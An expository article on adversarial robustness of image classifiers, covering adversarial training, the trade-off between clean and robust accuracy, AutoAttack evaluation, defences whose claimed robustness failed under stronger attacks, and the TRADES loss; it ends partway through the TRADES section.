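# Training objectives and classifier mixtures that balance clean and robust accuracy

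## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the frontier between them

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but someone can often make them return a wrong label by deliberately altering a photograph in ways too small for a person to notice. Engineers can train networks to withstand such changes, but these networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Researchers have tried to reduce these extra mistakes, mostly by changing the training objective and in some cases by combining the outputs of two networks.

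The last layer of a classifier outputs one number, the logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is 0 when the correct class has probability 1, about 0.69 at probability one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. A standard classifier is a network whose training uses only unperturbed images and aims only at getting those right.

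### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$, close to a real image $x$, that the classifier gets wrong. Closeness is usually defined by a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no red, green or blue value may change by more than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each value can change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, about 3% of the range, but even a tiny image has thousands of these values, and all of them can change at once.

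Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 10,000 held back for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes. ImageNet has much larger photographs and 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the $\ell_\infty$ budget of its public leaderboard at 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet, so the leaderboard's ImageNet results measure robustness to a weaker attack. These budgets follow earlier work and are small enough that no perturbation within them should change an image's true label.

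Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between the two the boundary error.

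Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of a large network. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a network whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against the same attack with twenty steps. A robust accuracy figure is therefore close to meaningless without the name of the attack. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

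### Adversarial training, one step at a time

Mądry and colleagues gave the standard recipe for training a robust classifier. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on average. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

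The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. For the inner part they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the budget around the original image. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

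If a colour value is 120 in the original photograph, the attack might start at 125, a random point within the budget. If the gradient shows that the loss rises as the value increases, the attack raises the value by exactly 2, to 127, because the sign function discards the gradient's size. If the gradient points up again, the next step would reach 129, which is 9 away from the original, so the projection cuts it back to 128. The attack adjusts every other value in the image at the same time by the same rule. After seven rounds, the training program computes the loss on the perturbed image with its original label and updates the network's parameters as in ordinary training. It then attacks the next batch using the updated network. Each parameter update therefore needs about eight passes through the network and back, compared with one in ordinary training.

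Two steps in this recipe rest more on experiment than on proof. First, PGD might stop at a poor local maximum and miss far worse perturbations nearby. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This rules out only those worse points that are easy to reach by following gradients. Second, a gradient computed at the perturbed image might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the group's training runs.

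### What robustness costs

Two CIFAR-10 entries on the RobustBench leaderboard show the size of the trade-off. Both are WideResNets, convolutional networks whose names give their depth and then a width multiplier. A standard WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The WideResNet-34-10 listed for the 2018 conference version of the adversarial training paper has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. On the 10,000 test images, the second network makes 764 more mistakes on clean images but classifies 4,404 images correctly under AutoAttack. The architectures differ a little, so training does not explain quite all of the gap, but Mądry and colleagues saw nearly the same drop in clean accuracy with a fixed architecture, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training.

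They also found that small networks that could learn the ordinary task predicted the same class for every image after PGD training.

Robust models beyond the 2018 pair also lose clean accuracy on average. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with standard models, matching architectures where possible. The average loss of clean accuracy at the $\ell_\infty$ budgets was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least reliable because many of the robust architectures there have no published standard result, so Bunzel substituted a related network. With exact matches only, the loss falls to 13.96 points. Even so, CIFAR-100 is clearly the harder case. In April 2026, the top entry in its RobustBench table had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy, the latter under the strongest attack on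 record for that model, while the top CIFAR-10 entry had 93.68% and 73.71%.

Researchers dispute whether the trade-off is inherent. Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy distribution in which it is. The label flips between neighbouring strips of width $\varepsilon$, so the classifier that is perfect on clean points fails on every point under attack, and a classifier that always gives the same answer is more robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that photographs are not like this. Imperceptible changes don't affect how people label a photograph, so an accurate and robust classifier exists, and on CIFAR-10 the clean-accuracy gap narrowed as the labelled training set grew. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved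 for two-class problems that, if the classifier can take any shape, the optimal robust decision boundary lies within a distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the ideal one, or of order $\varepsilon$ if the ideal boundary is smooth. Their finite-data version needs exponentially more samples as the input dimension grows, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions. None of these results gives the best pair of accuracies that a real network could reach on CIFAR-10, and the only evidence for that comes from the classifiers people have trained.

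### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of accuracy pairs achieved by classifiers that no other available classifier dominates.

Three RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 illustrate the rule. All three use the WideResNet-34-10 architecture and no extra data, and their robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack. The 2018 network has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The 2020 entry, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, has 84.52% and 53.51%. Its robust accuracy is more than nine points higher than the 2018 network's, but its clean accuracy is 2.6 points lower, so neither dominates the other. The 2022 entry, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, has 88.71% and 57.81%,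 so it dominates both.

The frontier depends on which classifiers are included. Among the CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard in April 2026, three lay on it when robust accuracy was taken as the lowest that any attack had produced. One was the adversarially trained network, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, which used 300 million synthetic training images. The other two, at 95.19% and 69.71% and at 95.23% and 68.06%, each combine a standard network with a robust one. The trade-off remains even though both combinations beat the standard WideResNet-28-10, an old and modest classifier, on both measures (94.78% and 0.0%). The best standard model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50% on clean images, so including it would put it on the frontier, however poor its robustness.

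A new method can either move along the existing curve between clean and robust accuracy or push that curve outward. Most robust training methods have a setting that trades one accuracy for the other, and changing it gives another point on the same curve. The simplest such setting is the perturbation budget used in training, since a network trained against smaller perturbations generally keeps more clean accuracy but is less robust. A new method pushes the curve outward if, at some level of clean accuracy, it is more robust than the old method with any setting that reaches the same clean accuracy.

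A single pair of clean and robust accuracies often isn't enough to tell whether a method improves on its baseline or only trades one accuracy for the other. If a paper reports three more points of clean accuracy and two fewer of robust accuracy than its baseline, the baseline might have matched those results with a slightly different setting. Checking this requires training the baseline at several settings and plotting its curve. The comparison must also use the same data and architecture, because either can shift the whole curve. Croce and colleagues, for example, mark entries that use extra data because it helps both accuracies.

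### A coin toss as the baseline

There is a cheap way to get any compromise between a standard and a robust classifier, with no new training at all. For each image, use the standard classifier with probability $q$ and the robust one otherwise. Write $C_s$ and $R_s$ for the standard classifier's clean and robust accuracy, and $C_r$ and $R_r$ for those of the robust one. The expected clean accuracy is $qC_s + (1-q)C_r$. Under attack, the expected accuracy is at least

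$$qR_s + (1-q)R_r.$$

To see why, take an image on which the robust classifier withstands every allowed perturbation. The coin picks that classifier with probability $1-q$, so the answer is correct with at least that probability whatever the attacker does. The same argument applies to the standard classifier with probability $q$, and averaging over images gives the formula. An attacker who sees the result of the coin flip before choosing the perturbation can reduce the accuracy to this value. One who has to choose first may not be able to, because a single perturbation then has to fool both networks. Varying $q$ from 0 to 1 therefore guarantees every point on the straight line between the two classifiers.

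In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) measured a suitable pair of networks on CIFAR-10, using twenty-step PGD and AutoAttack. The last row of the table shows the calculated results for the coin toss at $q = 0.5$.

| Classifier | Clean | Robust, PGD (20 steps) | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
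| Robust | 83.53% | 44.17% | 40.75% |
| Coin toss, $q = 0.5$ | 89.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% |

Robust accuracy and the line both depend on the attack, so a method and its baseline have to be evaluated under the same one. For a fair comparison, a method evaluated with AutoAttack should be compared using the endpoint at 40.75%, not the one at 44.17%.

Along the line between these two networks, each extra point of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 3.5 points. A method that starts from this robust classifier and gains two points on clean images but loses eight under attack does worse than the coin, which would lose about seven for the same clean gain.

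Few people would want to deploy the coin toss, because the same photograph could get different labels on two runs. This is one reason Croce and colleagues exclude randomized classifiers from their leaderboard. Replacing the coin with a fixed rule based on the pixels would make the answers repeatable, but it would remove the guarantee, because an attacker could look for a perturbation that makes the rule choose the standard network.

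The line is still useful as a minimum standard, and some published defences fall below it. Between the two RobustBench rows, it runs from 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy to 87.14% and 44.04%. At 90.84% clean accuracy, robust accuracy on the line is about 22.7%. *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2020 entry, has that clean accuracy but only 1.35% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its smaller network, a ResNet-18, hardly accounts for a shortfall of 21 points. *Sensible adversarial learning*, a 2019 entry with 91.51% clean accuracy, keeps 34.22% under AutoAttack, compared with about 19% on the line. It is less robust than the 2018 network but a much better compromise than choosing at random between the two RobustBench models.

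## How strong attacks test a claimed gain

Many papers measure robust accuracy using 20 steps of PGD with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. This attack misses adversarial examples that stronger attacks find. On the robust network of Bai and colleagues, it gave a robust accuracy 3.4 points higher than AutoAttack did.

Running PGD for more steps doesn't close its gap with AutoAttack. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 100 steps of PGD against ten of the top CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. Robust accuracy was 2.1 to 3.0 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack for nine of the models, and 6.9 points higher (74.96% instead of 68.06%) for the tenth, which combines a standard and a robust network. This combination ranked first of the ten under PGD but third under AutoAttack. PGD can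 distort comparisons in this way because it overstates the robustness of some methods much more than others.

### Why PGD misses adversarial examples

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame weak attacks on the fixed step size and the loss function. With a fixed step, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. The best step size also varies between networks, so a researcher who copies the step size from another paper may run a much weaker attack than its author did.

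The trouble with cross-entropy is visible in its gradient,

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the correct class has a logit 12 higher than every other class, each wrong class has a probability of about six in a million. The gradient is tiny but still usable, because PGD keeps only its sign. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every prediction the same, but it widens the gap to 120 and lowers the wrong classes' probabilities to about $10^{-52}$. Single-precision arithmetic cannot hold a number that small, so the computer stores 0 for each wrong class and exactly 1 for the correct one. Both terms of the gradient become zero, and PGD stays where it started.

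A training method that produces very large logits can unintentionally make gradients vanish, which causes attacks such as PGD to fail. Croce and Hein found this in the network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019), where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

This kind of saturation is one form of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. A classifier can also mask its gradients if its output jumps between values as the image changes, or if it adds random noise that changes the gradient's direction each time it is computed.

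### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack begins with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, it starts with steps of 16, large enough to cross the whole allowed region at once. It checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 of its 100 iterations, and more often after that. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. This first run uses cross-entropy, so it catches defences that were tested with a poor step size but not those with a saturated loss.

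The next part keeps the same step rule and replaces the loss. Write $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge s_3 \ge \dots$ for the logits sorted from largest to smallest, and $m$ for the largest logit of any wrong class. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{m - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

If the logits are 12, 9 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.3. Multiplying them all by 10 leaves it at −0.3, so large logits no longer hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

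$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}.$$

The targeted attack makes nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, this covers every wrong class. The targeted runs succeed on images where an untargeted attack gets stuck pursuing the most obvious wrong class, even though an allowed perturbation could make the model predict another.

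Croce and Hein used untargeted attacks to compare the step rules and losses on 43 models from several datasets. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most reliable version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%. The loss therefore mattered far more than the step rule, at least on these models, several of which had masked gradients.

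The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat. It uses gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, so a saturated softmax does not stop it. Square Attack, the last part, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that improve the attack according to the classifier's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries. It is the weakest of the four on ordinary robust networks, but it still works when the classifier's output changes so erratically that gradients are useless.

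The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Together they can break more images than any one attack alone. On one network from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 29.10%, and the four together reduced it to 26.93%. Running all four takes much more computation than twenty-step PGD, which needs about 40 forward and backward passes per image. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) count 9,727 passes for an image that survives all four attacks, including 5,000 for Square Attack.

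### Defences that lost their claimed robustness

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published or submitted papers. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

The table shows the result of each attack, in percent, for five of the CIFAR-10 networks. The claimed figures, also in percent, come from Croce and Hein's list. Feature scattering chooses training perturbations that push a batch's internal features away from the clean ones. Adversarial interpolation perturbs each training image towards another image and softens its label. Jacobian regularization trains a network so that its gradients look like natural images, and k-winners-take-all sets all but the largest activations in a layer to zero.

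| Network | Clean | Claimed robust | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
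| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The two versions of APGD differ by half a point on the 2018 network and by 27 points on the feature scattering network. On the latter, APGD with cross-entropy leaves robust accuracy above the 60.6% originally claimed, so a better step rule alone would have seemed to confirm the claim. An untargeted DLR attack leaves 48.96%, and targeting removes almost 12 points more. Square Attack also lowers this network's accuracy more than the cross-entropy attack does, which is a typical symptom of masked gradients.

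Adversarial interpolation was reported to beat the 2018 network by three points on clean images and by more than 20 under attack. Under AutoAttack, it is 7.6 points less robust than that network. It still offers a real compromise between clean and robust accuracy, since choosing at random between the standard and 2018 networks would give only about 26% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. Feature scattering also does well above what random choice would give. The Jacobian network does worse, with 0.26% robust accuracy where random choice would give about 5.7%. Its reported robustness did not hold up even against APGD with cross-entropy, so the original attack was probably just weak. However, Croce and Hein had to retrain this network from the released code, and their copy may differ from the original.

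High clean accuracy was a warning sign among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 8/255. The seven with the highest clean accuracy all lost at least 15 points of claimed robust accuracy, while only two of the other 18 lost more than six.

### RobustBench's rules and its second column

Croce and colleagues designed the leaderboard's admission rules around what AutoAttack can test. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, always give the same output for the same image, and compute that output without an optimization loop. In their experience, defences that break these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They concede that the rules may discourage some lines of research and plan to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

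Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, so the organizers can run AutoAttack themselves. They list results without a network only temporarily and mark them as unverified.

The leaderboard lists the AutoAttack result and, in a separate column, the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure any attack has produced. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this check. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random restarts instead of one, that network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

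### Where AutoAttack is too weak

Some entries near the top of RobustBench add a component to a network that was already robust. In April 2026 the leaderboard showed the following CIFAR-10 results, in percent.

| Entry | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known | Original network: clean | Original network: best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
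| MeanSparse, larger network | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 93.27 | 71.07 |

The stable neural ODE entry passes a robust network's features through a block that solves a differential equation. A simple attack reduced its robust accuracy to 64.20% by running APGD on the original network, without the block, and testing the resulting images on the full defence. The block had raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points, but under this attack its claimed gain of almost five points in robust accuracy became a loss of more than two.

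MeanSparse removes small variations of a network's features around their mean, which also removes much of the gradient. The stronger test used backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the real classifier forwards but replaces the component that obstructs gradients with a smooth one when computing them. Under this test, both MeanSparse entries scored lower than the networks they had started from, on both measures. AutoAttack flags the neural ODE entry as potentially unreliable but neither MeanSparse entry, so the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a result is reliable.

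The largest recent failure came from outside the leaderboard. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a 2024 defence, classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, reads predictions from several layers, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax that ignores the most extreme scores. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the official code. On CIFAR-10 it had 88.9% clean accuracy and 61.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They then built a stronger attack in stages:

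- PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%.
- Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbations, then trying them on the real defence, left 32.6%.
- Averaging each gradient over many random draws of the noise left 27.5%.
- More steps, more draws and a different loss left 11.3%.

Taking the better of this attack and a similar one based on APGD left robust accuracy at 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.6%. The tests used only 100 images, but the small sample cannot explain a gap of 51 points on CIFAR-10.

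Two checks revealed problems before anyone built the new attack. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes. The group also retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, and the original attack code found one only 60% of the time. The defence had looked credible because its gradients resembled recognizable objects, as those of robust networks often do, but evidently a network can have such gradients without being robust.

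Attacks can have errors too. The first version of this evaluation had a bug, found by the defence's author, that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The corrected version saves the attacked images and checks them with a separate program. Mixed classifiers also need attacks tailored to their design. Some runs of TRADES, which penalizes predictions that change under attack, have also appeared more robust than they were.

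### What newer general-purpose attacks add

Attacks published since 2024 find a few more adversarial examples than AutoAttack does on ordinary robust networks, usually in less time. MALT, by Melamed and colleagues, does this by choosing better target classes. AutoAttack targets the classes with the highest logits, but a class further behind may be easier to reach if its logit rises faster as the image changes. MALT therefore divides each class's logit gap by the size of that gap's gradient. A class with a gap of 5 and a gradient of size 5 is a better target than one with a gap of 2 and a gradient of size 1. MALT ranks 100 classes this way and runs targeted APGD on the best nine.

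MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 points more than AutoAttack on four CIFAR-100 models, and by 0.02 to 0.06 points more on five ImageNet models. It was about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100 and five times faster on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a better choice of targets could hardly help, because AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes.

Xie and colleagues instead changed the loss to the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. Combined with targeted APGD, their attack lowered the ten CIFAR-10 results by 0.02 to 0.15 points compared with AutoAttack, in a quarter of the time. They also tried an ensemble of 17 attacks, which lowered the mixed classifier's result by 0.99 points but the other nine by only 0.07 to 0.18 points. The small drops for those nine suggest that AutoAttack comes close to the limit of what current gradient attacks can find on such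 networks.

The million images in their title come from a different experiment, in which they attacked five ImageNet models on captioned web photographs and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. The share fell from above 59% on ImageNet's test images to below 19% on the web photographs. The same attack produced both figures, so attack strength can't explain the drop. The web photographs have no ImageNet labels, and many may show things outside the 1,000 classes, so the result is better evidence about unfamiliar images than about errors in the leaderboard.

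In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) combined attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, so one evaluation gives robust accuracy at every budget. They chose the combination using 17 models and tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations at the standard budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, which limit the total squared change instead of the change to each value, the combination was stronger by 1.5 points on average.

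The combination is mainly useful here for showing how much results depend on the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. When Scionis and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the $\ell_\infty$ ranking. But the combination contains no gradient-free attack, so it can't replace AutoAttack for testing defences that might mask their gradients.

### How large a gap has to be

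Even a perfect attack would leave sampling error, because the test set is only a sample of possible images. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of robust accuracy is 0.49 points at 60% accuracy on 10,000 images, so a 95% interval extends about one point either way. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 0.69 points on the 5,000 images of RobustBench's ImageNet test, 1.5 points on 1,000 images and 4.9 points on 100. Clean accuracy is a little more precise, with a standard error of 0.22 points at 95% accuracy on 10,000 images.

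If two classifiers near 60% had separate test sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.69 points, and a one-point gain could easily be luck. But they normally share a test set, and most images are easy for both or hard for both. A paired comparison uses only the images on which they differ. If $b$ images are robust only for the first classifier and $c$ only for the second, the standard error of the difference is

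$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 350$ and $c = 250$, the difference is still one point, but its standard error is only 0.24 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Leaderboards don't publish $b$ and $c$, so a reader who has only the two percentages has to use the larger standard error. By that measure, the smaller MeanSparse entry's deficit of 2.1 points against its original network is probably real. The larger entry's apparent gain is gone, although its deficit of 0.6 points could be due to chance.

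Random choices inside the attack hardly change the measured robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy averaged 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. Repeating the training with a new seed, however, gives a different network. A paired test can show that one network is better than another, but showing that its training method is better requires training several networks with each method. If runs of a method varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, for example, five runs of each of two methods would give their difference a standard error of about 0.25 points.

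## TRADES and its penalty on predictions that change under attack

Adversarial training computes its loss only on perturbed images, so it has no separate setting for how much clean accuracy should count. Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) in 2019. Its loss has one term for clean accuracy and another for robustness, with an adjustable weight on the robustness term. Researchers still use TRADES as a baseline. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, sets the robustness weight to 6, one of the two values in the original paper's main experiments.

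### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail on an image under attack for two reasons. Either it already mislabels the clean image, or it labels the clean image correctly but some perturbation within the budget changes its answer. No image falls into both groups, so the shares add up:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}.$$

The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is 100% minus robust accuracy, and the natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is 100% minus clean accuracy. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The 2018 adversarially trained network has a robust error of 55.96% under AutoAttack, made up of 12.86% natural error and 43.10% boundary error. The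 standard WideResNet-28-10 has only 5.22% natural error but 94.78% boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues' toy example of alternating strips, with numbers filled in, shows how the two errors can conflict. Let $x$ be a random number between 0 and 1, with a budget of 0.1. The true label is negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and keeps alternating in strips of that width. The Bayes classifier, the best possible one for clean data, follows these strips exactly and has no natural error. But each strip is only as wide as the budget, so an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring strip. For example, moving the positive point 0.53 to 0.47 makes the classifier label it negative. The boundary error and the robust error are therefore both 100%.

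A classifier that always answers "positive" has no decision boundary and hence no boundary error. It is wrong on half of the points, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%. If boundary errors get a weight of $w$, the total weighted error is $w$ for the Bayes classifier and 0.5 for the constant one, so the constant classifier is better when $w$ exceeds 0.5.

Photographs are unlike this example, as Raghunathan and colleagues object, but the decomposition holds for any classifier and any data.

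### The bound behind the loss

Gradient descent can't reduce these errors directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for an upper bound on the robust error that has useful gradients.

They worked with two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The classifier outputs a score $f(x)$ whose sign is its answer, so $f(x)y$ is positive when the answer is right. A surrogate loss $\phi$ replaces the count of mistakes. One example is the hinge loss, $\phi(a) = \max(1-a, 0)$, which is 0 for a confident right answer, 1 at the boundary, and larger still for wrong answers. Their Theorem 3.1 holds for any classifier, any data distribution and any $\lambda > 0$:

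$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier could have on this data, $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on clean points, and $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ is the lowest possible value of that average. The function $\psi$ depends on the surrogate and relates excess loss to excess error. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$.

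The term with $\psi$ bounds the excess natural error. It comes from a 2006 theorem by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. The theorem requires a surrogate loss whose expected value is always higher when a prediction favours the less likely label than when the prediction is the best one.

The last term is an upper bound on the boundary error. If a point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, some allowed $x'$ has a score with the opposite sign, so the product $f(x')f(x)$ is negative and $\phi$ is at least 1. The average of $\phi$ is therefore at least the share of points near the boundary. With the hinge loss and $\lambda = 1$, a point whose score an attack can push from 2 to −1 adds 3 to the total, although it counts as only one mistake.

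The TRADES proof also counts points near the decision boundary that the classifier already gets wrong, so the penalty does not use the true label. Training therefore favours predictions that stay the same under attack, even when they are wrong. MART and related losses try to correct this weakness.

Zhang and colleagues call the bound tight in a worst-case sense. They construct a distribution and a classifier for which the two sides are almost equal, so no uniformly better bound of this form exists. Their construction puts all the data on two points, uses a classifier that always predicts "negative", and makes $\lambda$ so small that the penalty nearly vanishes. This classifier has no decision boundary, so the example gives little evidence of how closely the penalty tracks a real network's boundary error.

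They also measured both sides for networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s. The bound exceeded the measured value by only 0.59 to 0.68 percentage points, but it was still about twice as large, because the robust error was itself between 0.57% and 0.66%.

### The loss for many classes

For a classifier that outputs a vector of probabilities $p(x)$, the TRADES loss in its usual form is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big],$$

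where $\beta = 1/\lambda$ is the trade-off weight. The KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) = \sum_i p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x')},$$

is 0 if the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

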